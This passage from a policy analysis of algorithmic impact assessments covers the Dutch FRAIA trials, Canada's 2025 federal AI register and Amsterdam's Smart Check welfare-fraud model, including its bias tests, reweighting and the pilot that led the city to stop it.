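Straatman and colleagues warn that organisations may come to treat FRAIA as a formality. They add that an unfavourable result is a reason to change or stop an algorithm, but organisations shouldn't take a favourable one as grounds for going ahead.

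These results probably show the method at its best. The organisations volunteered and had expert help, and the ministry struggled to find enough of them. Utrecht University was evaluating its own tool, and the project aimed to promote that tool and collect feedback, not to measure whether the algorithms improved. *Responsible AI Innovation in the Public Sector* (2025), a peer-reviewed article by facilitators from the university, covers the same 15 trials, so it doesn't add independent evidence.

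By July 2024, more than 20 Dutch government organisations had made FRAIA standard for their high- and medium-risk algorithms, according to the Council of Europe (2024). They evidently thought it worth the time, but adoption doesn't show how well they use it.

### Canada's register

In November 2025, Canada published its first register of AI across the federal government, listing 409 systems from 42 organisations. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry. They counted details such as who uses and who develops each system, and coded the descriptions for what they revealed about the technology, the bureaucracy around it and the human judgement involved.

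About 86% of the systems are for government staff to use, but they can still harm other people. The border agency, for example, has a tool that flags high-risk travellers and goods using 28 banks of personal data. Only officials use the tool, yet a traveller may miss a flight because of it. The register has almost nothing on how officers check the flags.

Most entries focus on what the technology can do and how much time it might save. Few explain how staff learn to use a system or recognise its mistakes. Some describe their system as a pilot, but others present theirs as reliable or don't mention uncertainty. For example, one tool checks identity documents for people who need a social insurance number. Its entry includes the phrase "when certain criteria are met", but leaves out problems such as poor images and new kinds of fraud.

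These gaps are good evidence of how little the public can learn from the register, but weaker evidence of what departments do, because a department could train its staff well and not mention it in a short entry. The coding also depended on judgement. One researcher did the first round and the team resolved disagreements through discussion, without calculating how often separate coders would have agreed.

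Departments had published 22 impact assessments in the directive's first five years, equal to about 5% of the register's 409 entries, though the two counts may not be directly comparable. Das and colleagues cite another count, in which 4% of 303 automated tools had a public government assessment.

Neither figure is a compliance rate. Software that translates documents or helps programmers write code plays no part in administrative decisions, so it doesn't need an assessment. Departments were still developing 44% of the registered systems, and some others may be too old for the directive to cover. The count of 22 also predates the register.

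Limiting the comparison to systems that use personal information doesn't solve the problem. There are 88 of these, about 21% of all the systems, and 22 would be a quarter of them. But an office chatbot can use personal information without deciding anything, and software that helps decide whether a company gets a licence may not use any. Departments could resolve this by stating on each entry whether the directive applies and, if so, linking to the assessment.

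A member of the public might not even find the right entry. Immigration officials have used software called Chinook to process visa and permit applications, and lawyers and journalists know it by that name. The register has no entry for Chinook, although Das and colleagues accept that the software could be listed under another name.

### Amsterdam's welfare-fraud model

In 2019, Amsterdam began designing Smart Check, a model to pick out welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit people at home, and they find no wrongdoing in more than half of the applications they investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more of the applications with serious errors.

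Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) comes from a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the newspaper Trouw and the non-profit newsroom Lighthouse Reports. The city gave the reporters several versions of the model, along with data on how it had evaluated real applicants.

Amsterdam took most of the precautions that experts recommend. It chose a type of model whose predictions people can trace, and limited it to 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and earlier benefits. It left out gender, nationality and age, as well as postcodes, which can reveal ethnicity. The Dutch Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists a data protection impact assessment and a FRAIA among the checks. The city also consulted Deloitte, which approved the project.

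A council of benefits recipients and advocates opposed the city's experiment. Its comments led the city to use fewer variables and to drop age. But the council still thought the experiment affected people's fundamental rights and was disproportionate, since only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. In March 2022 it called on the city to stop the experiment.

The city defined fairness as an equal chance of being wrongly flagged, whatever group an applicant belonged to. It tested the first version of the model in May 2022 and tested its caseworkers in the same way, which organisations rarely do. When the model turned out to be biased, the team reweighted the training data, giving less weight to applicants with non-Western nationalities who had made significant errors and more to those with Western nationalities. In 2023, the city piloted the model on nearly 1,600 real applications, which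 a person also reviewed.

| Stage | Who was more likely to be wrongly flagged | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Caseworkers | Dutch nationals and women | The baseline |
| First model, May 2022 | Non-Dutch nationals and men; people with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely as those with a Western one | Not good enough to use, because of the bias |
| Reweighted model | Dutch and non-Dutch nationals equally likely | 20% more accurate than caseworkers in internal tests |
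| Live pilot, 2023 | Dutch nationals and women | No better than caseworkers, and more people flagged than the city intended |

The test before launch showed that the model was seriously biased by nationality, even though nationality had been left out of its inputs. Only the pilot showed that the corrected model was biased in the opposite direction and no longer performed better than caseworkers.

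One possible explanation is that the city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations of people who had been selected for scrutiny, whereas the pilot covered ordinary applicants. The reweighting may also have gone too far.

Chance could explain some of the difference as well. Suppose that 800 of the pilot's applicants were men and 800 were women, and that the model wrongly flagged about 10% of each. The usual margin of error for the gap between them would be

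1.96 × √(0.10 × 0.90 / 800 + 0.10 × 0.90 / 800) ≈ 0.029

or about 3 percentage points. For a group of 100 people compared with the other 1,500, the margin would be about 6 points. A pilot of this size can therefore detect a large bias against women but could easily miss one against migrant women in a particular district. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city informally, had warned about overlapping groups like these before the pilot.

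The city also missed a bias against applicants with children. The reporters found that the model was more likely to wrongly flag them, and the city confirmed that its analysis hadn't covered this group. Data protection law prevented the city from sharing real applicants' records. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* explains that the reporters instead wrote tests, which officials ran on the data, returning only the totals. Other public bodies could use the same arrangement to let outsiders check a system without exposing anyone's records.

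In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. Some of the team had wanted about another year to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that revealed so much bias. The city estimated that it had spent €500,000 on the project, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

One view is that the checks worked. Amsterdam decided in advance that the model had to be both fair and better than caseworkers, found that it was neither, and stopped before using it on everyone. By contrast, Rotterdam and the French welfare agency CNAF had used fraud models without ever testing them for bias, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*.

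The benefits recipients could reply that they had given the right advice 20 months earlier, at no cost. The assessment led the city to abandon the model, but the city did not correct the process that the model was meant to improve. It went back to caseworkers who, by its own measurements, wrongly flag more women and Dutch nationals. It promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but postponed it several times.

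Amsterdam decided to stop mainly because of the pilot. If it had relied only on its documents and its tests on past cases, it would have had good reason to launch. Paper reviews can still be useful. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes argue in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* that Rotterdam could have identified its algorithm's bias beforehand by examining the categories in it and their history in Dutch welfare policy. Such a review takes few resources and can rule out a bad design early, but it can't establish that a promising design will work.

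### Why assessments miss problems

Self-interest is part of the explanation, as New York's unpublished bias audits suggest. One provider told FRA that it had not developed internal guidelines on fundamental rights because too few customers asked about them. Yet Amsterdam's team failed to build a fair system, even though it wanted one and knew that the city would cancel a biased one. A larger fine wouldn't have helped the team predict how the model would behave with new applicants.

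Missing information is another cause. Outside companies built 38% of the systems on Canada's register, so the departments that use them may not know how they work. In the Dutch trials, the developer's presence helped organisations answer technical questions and understand their own algorithms. But several developers found the sessions very time-consuming and said they would have to charge for them. A public body should therefore write the developer's participation into the contract before agreeing the price.

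Developers lack information too. One asylum software company told FRA that its team couldn't check whether the system's results were linked to protected characteristics, because it had no access to the necessary data. In such cases, only the authority that holds the data can run the check.

Timing causes problems even when everyone cooperates. A developer in the Dutch trials described a "catch-22": teams have to answer questions before they have decided enough about the system to answer them properly, but if they wait, they may already have spent the money and promised results by the time they answer. Amsterdam dealt with this sensibly by assessing the model at several stages, but before launch it could still test the model only on old cases.

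An assessment can also go out of date when the system changes. Amsterdam's reweighting changed which groups the model treated worse, so the results for the first version could not be relied on for the next. A vendor's routine update could have the same effect without the deployer noticing.

Public records can also go out of date. The Dutch Algorithm Register lists Smart Check as out of use, but the entry, last changed in September 2025, still describes the model as better than staff at choosing cases and as fairer on almost all sensitive characteristics. A city considering a similar model could read the entry and conclude that Amsterdam's had worked. The register would be more useful if organisations had to add the results of a pilot when they end it.

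### Improvements that the public can't see

Defenders of assessments can fairly object that most of this evidence comes from documents and interviews, which may miss benefits that come from conversations during the assessment. If a developer drops a harmful variable after a meeting, the published form may describe only the final design. An outsider would then see a low-risk system and might conclude that the assessment had achieved nothing.

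Amsterdam dropped age from its model and corrected the first version's bias before the model scored any live applications, though the public might never have known about this if reporters hadn't requested the files. The Dutch trials uncovered problems that participants took back to their organisations. An expert whose organisation assesses AI systems told FRA that many clients ask for extra checks on systems that aren't high-risk, although the AI Act doesn't require them. Some of those clients may only want to protect their reputation, but they are still having their systems checked.

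An unseen change may not be an improvement, though. One employer told the agency that it had replaced applicants' addresses in its data with their distance from the workplace, because an address can reveal social class. In a city where poorer people live far from the offices, distance could reveal class almost as well. The employer would have to compare results for richer and poorer applicants before and after the change to know whether it had helped.

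Amsterdam's reweighting shows why such improvements need checking. The careful correction passed the city's own tests, and Lighthouse Reports' analysis confirmed that it had equalised the error rates for Dutch and non-Dutch nationals. Without a pilot, it would have looked like a clear example of an assessment making a system fairer. An organisation that wants credit for a change made in private should keep the old version, run both versions on the same cases, and check the new one again on live cases.
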